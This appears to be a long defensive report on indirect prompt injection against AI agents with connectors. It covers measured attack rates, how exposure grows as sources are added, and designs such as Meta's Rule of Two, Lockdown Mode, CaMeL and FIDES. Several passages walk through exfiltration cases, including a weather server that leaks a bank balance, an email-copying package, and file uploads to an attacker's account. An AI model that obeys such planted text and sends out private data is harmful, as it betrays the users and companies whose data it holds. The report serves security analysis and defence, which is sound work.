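VentureBeat is the source for Opus 4.5. The figures for Opus 4.6 are without safeguards; with them, the rate after 200 tries was 57.1%.

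The formula goes wrong mainly because a published rate is an average over many scenarios, some much easier to attack than others. All of PromptArmor's percentages fit a total of 210 runs per model, which would be 42 test cases run five times each. On that reading, Gemini 4 Carbon obeyed the planted text in five runs, or 2.4%. All five could come from one test case that worked every time, while the other 41 never worked. An attacker using that one attack would succeed on the first try, and an attacker using any of the others could send it 50 times and always fail. The formula's 70% would be wrong for both.

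Repeating an attack also adds little if the new attempt closely resembles the last, because a model that ignored an instruction once will probably ignore a reworded version for the same reason. The Waterloo researchers suspected that the attack programs had this weakness.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Radware's ShadowLeak email, for example, worked only after several rewrites, so a rate measured on the first version would have been close to zero. Gray Swan found that contestants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate for three weeks.

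According to Help Net Security, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained with the Waterloo researchers' defence, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots. The models were small and the test deliberately used difficult cases, but a fixed list of attacks would have missed most of the remaining risk.

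The number of tries an attacker gets depends partly on the data source. An attacker can send thousands of entries to a web server's log with little effort, or file a support ticket and read the reply before trying again. The model can obey text planted in a document store only if a search retrieves it. Companies that connect more sources to the model give attackers more places to try.

### Planted text outside the laboratory

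People already plant instructions for AI systems on public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two search engines that list internet-connected machines brought the total to about 15,300.

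The common aims of this text included stopping AI systems from using a site's content, identifying automated visitors, promoting a product or source, and disrupting the model's task. Most of it had little to do with stealing data. Site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions in the web archive on their own pages. Users had planted only 1.8%, for example in comments, and these are the closest match to a stranger planting text in a company's records.

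Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing such text. The models obeyed it in at most 8% of trials, with the highest rates among smaller models reading plain text. When the pages kept the code that marks their headings, comments and other parts, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

The study probably misses the attacks that matter most to companies. The researchers searched for nearly 4,000 known phrases and checked the matches, so they would overlook text written like a routine business request, the kind that worked best on Wu and colleagues' email agents. They also searched a public web archive, which contains no private mailboxes or support tickets.

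Criminals appear to be interested in prompt injection. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. Two months later, Barracuda found phishing emails that targeted both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. Niu and colleagues cite counts of more than 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's official marketplace, where users download instruction files for their agents. This route differs from an email or a support ticket because the user has to install the skill.

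None of the disclosures and studies named so far documents a confirmed case of a criminal using planted text to steal data from a company's connected mailbox, support desk, sales system, document store or logs. The data thefts that worked were researchers' tests.

Companies might not notice such a theft. In several of those tests the user saw a normal answer, and the system may record only that an employee's assistant read files the employee could open. Criminals may also have had little need for planted text so far. The thieves who copied Cloudflare's support cases, for example, needed only a stolen credential.

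## How exposure grows with each connected source

In the Harlow Freight example, the software firm's assistant could at first search only the shared drive. Then somebody asked to connect the mailbox, and later the sales system, the support desk, the logs and the web. Each connection made the assistant more useful and looked small enough to approve.

Connecting a new source can change four quantities, which grow in different ways, but people often sum up the risk in a single number. One such figure, 92% for ten connectors, has been widely repeated since 2025.

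| Quantity | Question it answers | What a new source does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete path | Can planted text get any data out at all? | Turns a "no" into a "yes" if it supplies the last missing role |
| Reachable data | How much could one successful attack take? | Adds whatever private data it holds |
| Entry points | In how many places can an outsider write? | Adds one if outsiders can write to it |
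| Ways out | How many channels must the company guard? | Adds at least one if it can send anything |

### Counting the paths

A path is one combination of an entry point, a private source and a way out. For example, an instruction arrives in a support ticket, the agent reads a contract from the drive, and the contract leaves by email. Within one session, any entry point can combine with any private source and any way out, so the number of paths is:

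entry points × private sources × ways out

The table adds the firm's six sources one at a time. It assumes that the drive never contains text from outsiders and that the assistant can't send anything through the sales system. It also assumes that the display showing the assistant's answers loads nothing from outside, so an image address can't carry data away.

| Source added | Roles it supplies | Entry points | Private sources | Ways out | Paths |
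|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal drive | Private source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mailbox | All three | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sales system with a web form | Private source, entry point | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Support desk | All three | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Logs | Private source, entry point | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Web browsing | Entry point, way out | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 |

The step from 0 to 2 paths matters most because a thief needs only one, even though later steps add far more. Before the firm connects the mailbox, no stranger can write to the assistant and the assistant can't send anything to a stranger. Afterwards, one email could be enough to steal a file from the drive.

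The timing of that step depends on the order in which the firm connects its sources. If it starts with the drive, the sales system and the logs, it has two entry points and three private sources but no paths, because no data can leave. Adding the mailbox then raises the number of paths from 0 to 12. A manager who had approved the first three connectors without trouble might expect the fourth to carry a similar risk.

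If the display loads images, every row gains one more way for data to leave. The mailbox row then has 4 paths and the last row has 100. The drive and the sales system together would have two paths even without the mailbox. Companies exposed to ForcedLeak, where data left Salesforce in an image address, were in roughly this position. The drive also becomes an entry point once staff save suppliers' PDFs there, which gives the full set of six 90 paths even if the display doesn't load images.

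An assistant with 75 paths isn't 75 times as likely to leak as an assistant with one, because all the paths run through the same model. If the model ignores a planted instruction in an email, it will probably ignore a similar one in a ticket. Some paths are also harder to exploit than others, and a mailbox counts as one way out even though the assistant may be able to use it to reply, forward and attach files.

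Closing one of the five entry points would leave 60 of the 75 paths, and closing one of the three ways out would leave 50. Eliminating all 75 requires reducing one of the three numbers to zero, and the number of ways out is the smallest.

### How much one attack could take

Each private source adds its contents to what the assistant can reach, but connecting the sources also changes who can steal from them. Before the firm connected its logs, a stranger who wanted a contract from the drive had to get text into an email, a lead form or a ticket. Now a single web request that appears in the logs might be enough. A well-guarded store becomes about as open to attack as the least guarded source in the same session.

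*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system for everyday work. Text planted in any one of them could be used to take data from all of them. The paper adds that people without technical training may not realise that each tool they enable gives an attacker more opportunities.

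The number of private sources is a poor measure of how much data they hold. The sales system counts as one source whether the assistant's login opens 40 customer records or all 9,000. Two sources can also reveal more together than separately. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists an agent that combines harmless results, such as a name, a location and a schedule from three different places, into a sensitive one. Together, those three results show where a particular person will be and when.

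### Two connectors that are harmless apart

Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, built a complete path from two servers that each lacked part of it. One gave Claude access to a bank account at Monzo, a British bank. The other was Anthropic's published example of a weather server, to which the researchers had added fewer than 25 lines of code. The data moved as follows:

1. The user, who was one of the researchers, installs both servers in Claude's desktop app.
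2. The user asks for a forecast through a ready-made prompt that the weather server offers. The prompt presents the user's bank balance as helpful for weather advice.
3. The agent finds the balance tool on the bank's server and reads the balance.
4. The agent calls a tool on the weather server, which sends the balance, the user's location and the time to an outside web address.

The two servers never communicated directly. The weather server supplied the planted text and a way to send data out, the bank's server supplied the private data, and the agent passed that data to the weather server, completing one path for theft.

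The account belonged to the researcher, so the attack had no real victim. The app asked for approval before each tool call, including the one that sent the balance out. Croce and South assumed that an ordinary user would accept these requests because they looked like part of a personalised forecast, but they didn't test this on anyone else. The user also had to install a malicious server, which is more than most of the attacks on email or support tickets required.

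The number of paths grows more slowly than exponentially as servers are added. If every server supplied all three roles, ten servers would have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 paths, and each doubling of the number of servers would multiply the paths by eight. Croce and South write that each new server expands the attack surface "exponentially", but under exponential growth that factor would increase with each doubling.

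The same thing can happen without a malicious server. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an agent connected to two MCP servers that both worked as intended, one that fetched web pages and one that converted files to a simple text format. When the user asked for a summary of a page, text hidden in the page made the agent read a local file, and the server with network access sent the contents out. Each tool call looked normal by itself, so the harm was visible only in the whole sequence.

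*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal separately can still reach it together. This happens when the goal needs a combination of abilities and neither agent has all of them. A company that checks its connectors one at a time can therefore approve every one and still end up with an unsafe set. The proof doesn't show how common such sets are.

### Where the 92% comes from

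*Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* (Pynt, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how common risky MCP setups are. Golan Yosef, chief security scientist at Pynt, a firm that sells security for software interfaces and AI agents, examined popular setups from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks. He checked whether each one had a sensitive capability, such as running code, handling files or calling a powerful interface, and whether it processed input from an untrusted source, such as email, Slack messages or web pages.

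Pynt reported that 72% of the servers it studied had at least one sensitive capability, 13% took untrusted input, and 9% had both traits, which it classed as high risk. It estimated that the chance of a setup being high risk rises from 9% with one server to 52% with three and 92% with ten.

These figures invite a check, because the shares for single servers determine what random combinations should look like. Let *s* be the share with a sensitive capability, *u* the share that takes untrusted input, and *b* the share that does both. Draw *n* servers at random. The chance that none of them has a sensitive capability is (1 − s)^n, and the chance that none takes untrusted input is (1 − u)^n. Subtracting both from 1 removes the sets with neither trait twice, so they have to be added back once. The chance that a set has both traits somewhere in it is therefore:

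1 − (1 − s)^n − (1 − u)^n + (1 − s − u + b)^n

With Pynt's shares and three servers, the formula gives 1 − 0.28³ − 0.87³ + 0.24³, or about 33%, while Pynt published 52%. With ten servers, the formula gives 75%, while Pynt published 92%.

*MCP Poses Security Risks*, an independent summary of the research, notes that Yosef didn't disclose the formula or method behind the estimates. The three shares probably describe separate groups, so that 72% of the servers had only a sensitive capability, 13% only took untrusted input, 9% did both and 6% did neither. That would mean 81% had a sensitive capability in total and 22% took untrusted input. Putting those totals into the same formula reproduces every figure Pynt published.

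| Servers combined | Pynt's figure | Random draws, if the 72% and 13% include the 9% | Random draws, if the three groups are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | Over 70% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 92% |

Pynt therefore probably used random draws, and either its description of the shares or its calculation is wrong. Its press release describes the 9% as servers that "combined both above traits" and the 72% as those with "at least one" sensitive capability, which suggests that the larger groups include the smaller one. If so, the figure for ten servers should be 75%. If the calculation is right instead, the release understated how many servers had each trait. The published material isn't enough to tell which is wrong.

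Both figures describe sets of connectors, but many readers took them for the chance of exploitation. VentureBeat reported that ten MCP plugins create "a 92% probability of exploitation". Pynt had encouraged this reading by writing of "exploitation risk", although Yosef's own page labels the same figures "high-risk". The calculation estimates how often ten servers picked at random would include both traits. It leaves out attackers, the model and any user who might refuse a request. If 92 of 100 such sets were high risk and a model obeyed planted text one time in ten, a single attack on each set would succeed about nine times.

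Two more features of the method limit what the figures mean for data theft. The high-risk rating requires only untrusted input and a sensitive capability, not a way to send data out. A server that reads web pages and writes to the user's disk would qualify, though it might be unable to send a file to anyone. The figures also assume that users choose connectors at random, but a sales team will almost certainly want email and customer records together, while a programmer might connect ten tools that all read public documentation.

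The published curve flattens as servers are added, contrary to VentureBeat's claim that the threat "compounds exponentially with each addition". The second server adds 27 percentage points and the third adds 16, while going from five servers to ten adds only about 21 in total. The increases shrink because, after the first few servers, most random sets that will ever include both traits already do.

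### What a census of servers found

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured the three roles separately. They collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and a list of open-source projects. A language model read each tool's description and judged whether the tool could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, and three reviewers checked its judgements. The researchers then ran the tools to see whether they could do what their descriptions suggested.

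Based on their descriptions alone, 5,666 tools looked potentially risky. A practical test confirmed the risk for only 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools examined. These belonged to 370 servers, so 27.2% of the servers had at least one risky tool.

Of the 1,360 servers, 128 could serve as an entry point, 155 could read private data and 96 offered a way out, but only two could do all three. A server's role depends largely on what the service is for. Servers for email and other communication were the most likely to have a working way out, at 37%. Social media servers had the highest share of entry points, and servers for software development and testing had the highest share of tools that read private data. An employee who connects one of each for good reasons may assemble a complete path for stealing data.

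The census probably misses many of the servers that matter most to companies. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that Zhao and colleagues couldn't easily get, such as ones that required a credit card or a company login. These servers are more likely than most to hold business records. Others needed complicated supporting software or didn't run reliably. The 27.2% is therefore better read as a minimum.

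Applying the random-draw method to the census and requiring all three roles gives a complete path in about 1% of sets of three servers and 21% of sets of ten, far below Pynt's 52% and 92%. The two studies counted different things. Pynt's sensitive capabilities include many actions that expose no private data, and it looked only at popular setups and didn't require a way to send data out. The census counted only what worked in a test.

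Another security firm, Rapid7, studied its own sample of working MCP servers and reached a less alarming conclusion than Pynt. Most servers were low risk individually, and the ability to run arbitrary code, which features in many warnings, was the least common capability it found. Rapid7 concluded that the real risk comes from combining capabilities, such as a database query in a system that can also chain tools together. It gives examples but does not estimate how many companies have such combinations.

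A company that knows which connectors it uses doesn't need these percentages, because it can list the connectors' roles and check whether all three are present, as in the table of the software firm's sources.

### Why a path may still fail

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a complete path led to a leak. They built ten chains of real tools and ran each one ten times in Cursor, a programming tool, with approval requests turned off. Nine chains joined tools from different servers, and one stayed inside a single mail server. The table shows five of the ten chains.

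| Where the planted text was | Data the agent was meant to take | Way out | Successes in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | A file on the user's computer | Gmail message | 8 |
| Web page | An Excel workbook | New document in Feishu, a workplace app | 6 |
| Web page | The results of a database query | New task in Linear, a project tracker | 1 |
| Web page | Items from a work-planning board | Name of a folder in a music collection | 0 |
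| Email | Other messages in the same mailbox | Email | 3 |

Every chain in the table counts as one path, but the success rates range from 0 to 8 in ten. The researchers think the agent follows a chain more readily when its tools belong together. Emailing a file is ordinary, whereas no sensible task involves copying work plans into the name of a music folder. If they are right, the connectors people choose for one job are riskier than a random set of the same size, because the tools already fit together.

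The model made an even larger difference. The researchers ran the chain from web page to file to Gmail with seven models in several apps, using three versions of the planted text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of its 75. The path was the same every time, so counting paths would not have shown this difference.

Those are 2025 models, and three prepared texts are a mild test. But turning off approvals removed a safeguard that only some users would have had. Zhao and colleagues cite published figures showing that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let an agent run with full automatic approval. A company that relies on approvals to prevent data theft should check how many of its staff have turned them off.

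### One source can be enough

Connecting fewer sources may not prevent an attack, because one connector can be enough. The mail server attack in the table succeeded in 3 of 10 tries with one connector, compared with 33 of 90 for the nine chains that needed tools from different servers. Ten tries are too few to tell whether those rates differ. Wu and colleagues hijacked 63 mail assistants, all of which could be attacked through the mailbox alone.

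A single malicious connector can also steal data without any planted text. VentureBeat reports that the security firm Koi found a version of postmark-mcp, an MCP package for sending email, that secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside address. The model did what its user asked. VentureBeat names no company that lost data this way, but the package was publicly available, whereas the weather server was a researcher's demonstration. A path count would have missed this package because it assumes that every connector works as described.

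A long list of connectors can still be fairly safe. Ten tools that search public reference works contain entry points but no private source, so there is no path from one to the other. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) studied a different attack, which extracts the knowledge behind an agent's tools, and found that adding irrelevant tools to reach a total of 20 had only a limited effect on it. The result doesn't directly apply to planted text, but it fits the view that the number of tools matters less than what they can do together.

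It is therefore better to count what the agent can use during one task than what the company has connected. A small pilot, *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), compared ways of giving an agent its tools. Planted text achieved the attacker's goal in 14.8% of 108 runs with ordinary tool calls, and in none when software selected about 2.4 tools for each task. The paper attributes the absence of successful attacks mostly to the selection, because the tools the attacker needed were usually unavailable.

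That protection depends on who selects the tools. *Beyond Plain MCP* also tested adding one malicious tool to the catalogue. When the tool's description said it must be chosen, the language model selecting the tools included it in all 39 tasks. The model never included it with either of two milder descriptions. An outsider who can write a tool's description may therefore be able to restore the missing role. An agent that can call on other agents, as ServiceNow's could, may also restore it, because those agents' tools then count too.

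The software firm could cut its paths from 75 to two by separating its sources. The drive, the sales system and the logs would share one session with no way to send data out, while web browsing, the mailbox and the support desk would each have their own session. That would leave one path in the mailbox and one in the support desk, provided that nothing carries text between the sessions, as saved memories can.

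A manager can use the same reasoning to decide which requests deserve the closest look. Adding web browsing to the assistant that already has the other five sources raises the count from 40 to 75 but gives a thief few new possibilities. Adding it to an assistant that reads only the internal drive raises the count from 0 to 1. The second request deserves more scrutiny, though it looks more modest, because it makes it possible for the first time for a stranger's web page to get the firm's files sent out.

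## Limiting what planted text can reach

Filters that look for planted text won't reliably close any of the 75 paths in the software firm's assistant. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes how 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking. Human contestants defeated all 12, and attacks that the researchers kept revising succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

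A company can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and use ordinary software to limit the damage. OpenAI similarly advises companies that permission controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". Each of these controls weakens one part of the lethal trifecta and makes the assistant less useful.

### Giving a thief less to take

If the assistant uses the account manager's own login rather than a shared service account, it can reach 40 customer records instead of 9,000. The drawback is that shared agents can no longer answer a colleague's questions from records that the colleague isn't allowed to see.

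The limit has to be in the software, not in the model's instructions. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of agents that use web services, recommends having the software set any detail that depends on who is asking. For example, if the model supplies the customer number to a tool that fetches orders, planted text can make it supply someone else's. Taking the number from the sign-in prevents this. The study also found that interfaces which were harder to attack sometimes no longer supported legitimate work.

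An assistant with a read-only connection can't change records, so it can't copy stolen tokens into a ticket the way the assistant did in the Supabase test. Supabase also lets developers switch off groups of tools that an assistant doesn't need. If a sales agent has read-only access, someone has to update the records by hand after each call, which is one of the chores the agent is meant to remove.

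Passwords and keys are good to remove first because a model rarely needs them to answer a question. Before text goes into a search index, software can look for strings in a known format and replace each one with a label such as "API key removed". Cloudflare could find 104 of its own tokens in old tickets because it knew their format. Passwords in the middle of a sentence have no fixed format, so some will get through. The software should also check attachments, since the session tokens stolen from Okta were in uploaded files.

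The timing matters because an index keeps its own copy of the text, so a key deleted from a document may stay in the index until the next update. A connector that queries the outside system on request has no index, so the filter has to check each result before it reaches the model. Engineers sometimes need to know which key caused a fault, and keeping the last four characters usually lets them identify it.

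The software can also fetch individual fields instead of whole records. To tell the account manager where the renewal stands, the assistant needs the stage and the closing date, but not Dana's telephone number or a salesperson's note about the finance director. Somebody has to decide in advance which fields each kind of question needs, so this suits routine work better than open-ended research.

None of these measures removes a path. They reduce what a thief gets at the end of one.

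### Keeping strangers' text out of private sessions

An agent could also handle outsiders' text and private data in separate sessions, so that planted text can't reach that data. The software has to track what each session has read, because once an agent has opened the pricing memo, the memo stays in its context window even if the agent loses access to the drive. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes "sticky" properties. Once a session has touched sensitive data or untrusted text, the software keeps that session marked, and any helper agents inherit the mark. The agent can't clear the mark by asking for a new session, because only the owner's request for a new task creates one. The scheme assumes that the software discards the session's context and memory when the session ends, and it can't track data that has passed to an unrelated person or program.

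Answering the account manager's question, however, requires combining an outsider's email with a memo and a customer record. In the "dual LLM" design that Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools. The second model could read Harlow Freight's email and fill in a short form on whether the customer will renew and by what date. Planted text might make it enter the wrong answer, but a yes-or-no field cannot hold an instruction.

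The form also can't record anything its designer didn't expect. Harlow Freight will renew if it can keep last year's price, and a yes-or-no field leaves out that condition. A free-text box could hold the condition, but it would also let planted text reach the model that has the tools. *Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent that has read outside text passes hints of limited length to the agent that acts.

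### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turns this reasoning into a rule for developers. Until somebody can reliably detect planted text, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can use sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

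If a task needs all three, the agent should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary email assistant.

| Properties the assistant keeps | What changes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| A and C | It has no access to sensitive data or systems | Help with the real mailbox |
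| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

An agent can also change which two capabilities it has partway through a session. Meta's example is an agent that starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any planted text from the web is still in the context window, but the agent can no longer send data out.

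The rule covers more than the lethal trifecta because C includes changing things as well as sending data. Willison called the rule the best practical advice available while no defence against injection is reliable.

Meta's diagram at first marked each pair as safe. Developers objected because an agent with properties A and C can still do damage, such as by sending spam, even if it has no access to private data. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". It also states that following the rule alone isn't enough, and that a person may blindly confirm a warning.

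A harder objection to the rule is that many products are useful because they have all three properties. A support agent, for example, reads strangers' tickets, looks up their accounts and replies. Meta admits that the rule fits background work badly, since nobody is there to approve anything. Adding an approver who clicks "yes" to everything leaves the agent with all three properties.

The rule also depends on knowing which inputs to trust. A developer who overlooks the web forms that feed a sales system, or the suppliers' PDFs in a shared drive, may conclude that an agent has only two of the properties when it has all three.

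### Blocking the ways out

Willison considers the means of sending data out the easiest of the three roles to remove without making an assistant much less useful. The account manager can still ask about mail, contracts and prices if the chat window doesn't load outside images and the assistant can't make web requests. These limits most affect research that needs live web pages.

Many products allow requests only to a list of approved addresses, but such lists have failed when outsiders could also receive data at an approved address. In January 2026, PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by having it upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own file service. The default list in Google's programming tool Antigravity included a public site where anyone can collect incoming requests. A company should therefore check who else can receive data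 at each approved address.

OpenAI offers a broader block as an optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which it began extending to personal accounts and small businesses in June 2026. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes the setting's effects.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
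| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel | Users can't give it network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but uploaded files still work |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |
| Apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the protections |
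| Apps in workspaces that a company manages | Administrators decide |

The setting would have turned off the deep research feature that leaked an employee's address in Radware's ShadowLeak test. The last row of the table shows its main weakness for companies. OpenAI tells administrators not to enable apps they don't trust, or any write action whose result an attacker might see. Replying to a support ticket is such an action, because the customer who opened the ticket may be the attacker.

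OpenAI says the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. Planted text in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still change an answer. Memory stays on, and a user can turn the setting off for a single chat, so a false memory saved in a protected chat might affect an unprotected one.

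Willison likes the setting because fixed rules enforce it, rather than a model that planted text could also fool. He adds that its existence implies ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect users against a determined thief. OpenAI's security chief has said the setting is meant only for people whose role or data puts them at higher risk.

### Asking a person before sending

A system can also let the model send data out only when a person approves. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of human approval, which Willison summarises. It recruited 1,053 paid developers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the developers, 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked 89% of these commands.

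The developers weren't protecting their own employers' data, so they may have been less careful than usual. The result still suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a busy employee's approval to stop data theft. An outside firm hired by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models with the automatic check on, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any such check would catch a request that looks like an ordinary step in the work.

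*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes that, to prevent misleading approval requests, trusted software should build each request from the action itself, show the agent's own explanation in a separate area marked as untrusted, and make the approval valid for that action only. This would have helped in the WhatsApp test, where the confirmation box showed only the beginning of the message. But the paper acknowledges that a person can still approve a harmful action when it is accurately described.

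Approval works best when requests are rare. If the assistant asks only once a day for permission to email somebody new, the account manager will probably read the request. Asking causes a short delay, and overnight work that needs approval has to wait until morning.

### Why cutting off the network didn't stop the leak

The support desk is a hard case because it must read and answer strangers' messages. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical example in which a developer who runs a small booking website alone gives the agent OpenClaw access to support email and the live customer database. The developer sends the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

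A malicious customer sends a support email with planted text in an attachment. The agent reads it, queries other customers' records and sends them out. For this to work, the attacker has to succeed at two things: taking over the agent and getting the data out. The researchers rated every route to each as low (1), moderate (2) or high (3). An attacker will use the easiest route but needs both steps, so the rating for the whole attack is:

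likelihood = the smaller of (easiest way to take over the agent, easiest way out)

risk = likelihood × impact

Losing customer records counts as a high impact, so with no controls the risk is 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum.

The developer could run the agent's commands in a sandbox (an isolated space) with no network connection, so that they can't send the records to an outside server. But the tool that sends messages runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email the records. It can also put them in the address of an image in its Telegram reply, and the app fetches the image automatically. The sandbox blocks only one of these three routes, and the easiest is still open and rated high, so the risk is still 9.

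Two further controls brought the risk down to 3. One is a list of permitted email recipients, and the other is software that removes or rewrites web addresses containing data before a reply reaches Telegram. Every way of sending data out now rates as low, and the risk is 1 × 3. The chance of an attacker taking over the agent is still high, because it is supposed to read customers' emails.

The reduction to 3 depends on who is on the list. A support agent has to write to customers, and the attacker is a customer, so a list of all customers would let the records go out in an ordinary reply. A list of colleagues would stop that, but then a person would have to answer every email. The agent's browser also runs outside the sandbox, so a developer who copies this setup should restrict the browser's requests too.

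The researchers also rated the chance that the agent damages the database by accident. For example, the developer might ask it to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and it might cancel paid ones too. A read-only login lowered the rating from 6 to 3, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from reading the records.

All of these scores are expert judgements about an imagined system. Nobody ran the attack, so the scores are useful for comparing controls but don't predict how often a theft would succeed.

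### Labels that travel with the data

The measures so far treat a whole session as safe or unsafe. Information-flow control instead has software label each piece of data and use the label to determine where that data may go.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) combines labels with the dual LLM design. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe how it works:

1. The main model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
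2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an outsider's text, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed form, such as a client's name.
4. The software records where each value came from and checks it against the company's rules before every tool call.

An email can't add a step to the plan, because the plan exists before anyone opens the email. If planted text changes a recipient's address, the software can detect that the address came from an untrusted email and block the contract from being sent there.

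Microsoft's FIDES lets the model plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Anything made from two documents may go only to people who may read both. Suppose the account manager and the finance director may read the pricing memo, and the account manager and Dana may read the contract. The readers of a summary of both are:

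{account manager, finance director} ∩ {account manager, Dana} = {account manager}

The software would refuse to email that summary to Dana, whatever the model had read. A second rule allows consequential actions only when the decision and its details come from trusted data. A company can apply either rule or both to each tool.

If the main model read one untrusted email, everything it did afterwards would be untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email separately and showing the main model only a name for it. When a user asks the agent to check the latest emails for a meeting request and add it to the calendar, a second model reads the emails and answers yes or no to whether they contain one. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants, and the main model passes these to the calendar tool without seeing them.

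A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from eight options carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An attacker who controls such a short answer can cause a false meeting but can't give the main model a new instruction, so a company can decide that the answer is safe enough to act on.

### What the labels guarantee and cost

Costa and colleagues prove that their system can enforce explicit secrecy, which means private data can't be copied, directly or through a chain of steps, into a place where its label forbids it. The property doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emails Dana only when the firm's lowest price is above a certain figure, Dana learns something about the price even if the email doesn't mention it. The guarantee also depends on correct labels and well-chosen rules. Planted text can still make a summary empty or false.

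The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some of which include planted text. The table shows results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that, in the researchers' judgment, the benchmark scored wrongly.

| Setup | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
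| FIDES, rules off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Ordinary agent, rules on | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped the attacks, and hiding untrusted text let the agent complete some tasks that the rules would otherwise have blocked. Average completion across the four kinds of task still fell from about 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES with its rules on. A stronger model, o1, used FIDES better and completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for the weaker model.

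Many of the failures were intended. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which is also how an injection works. The software can't tell which instructions the user would welcome, so it blocks both.

The test favored FIDES in one respect. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write.

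### Newer designs

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task completion. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, it stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's rules halved the number of banking tasks it completed. The researchers also found that CaMeL can fail to track a secret when the secret determines which part of the program runs. Their agent, Randori, always keeps its checks on. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Randori's guarantee has a computer-checked proof.

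CaMeL's protection against false data depends on how strictly it applies its labels. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL on planted text that supplies wrong information instead of orders. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 25.0% with the two models separated but no label rules, 23.1% with CaMeL's normal rules, and 0% with its strict ones. The paper warns that writing complete rules is much harder in a real company than in a benchmark.

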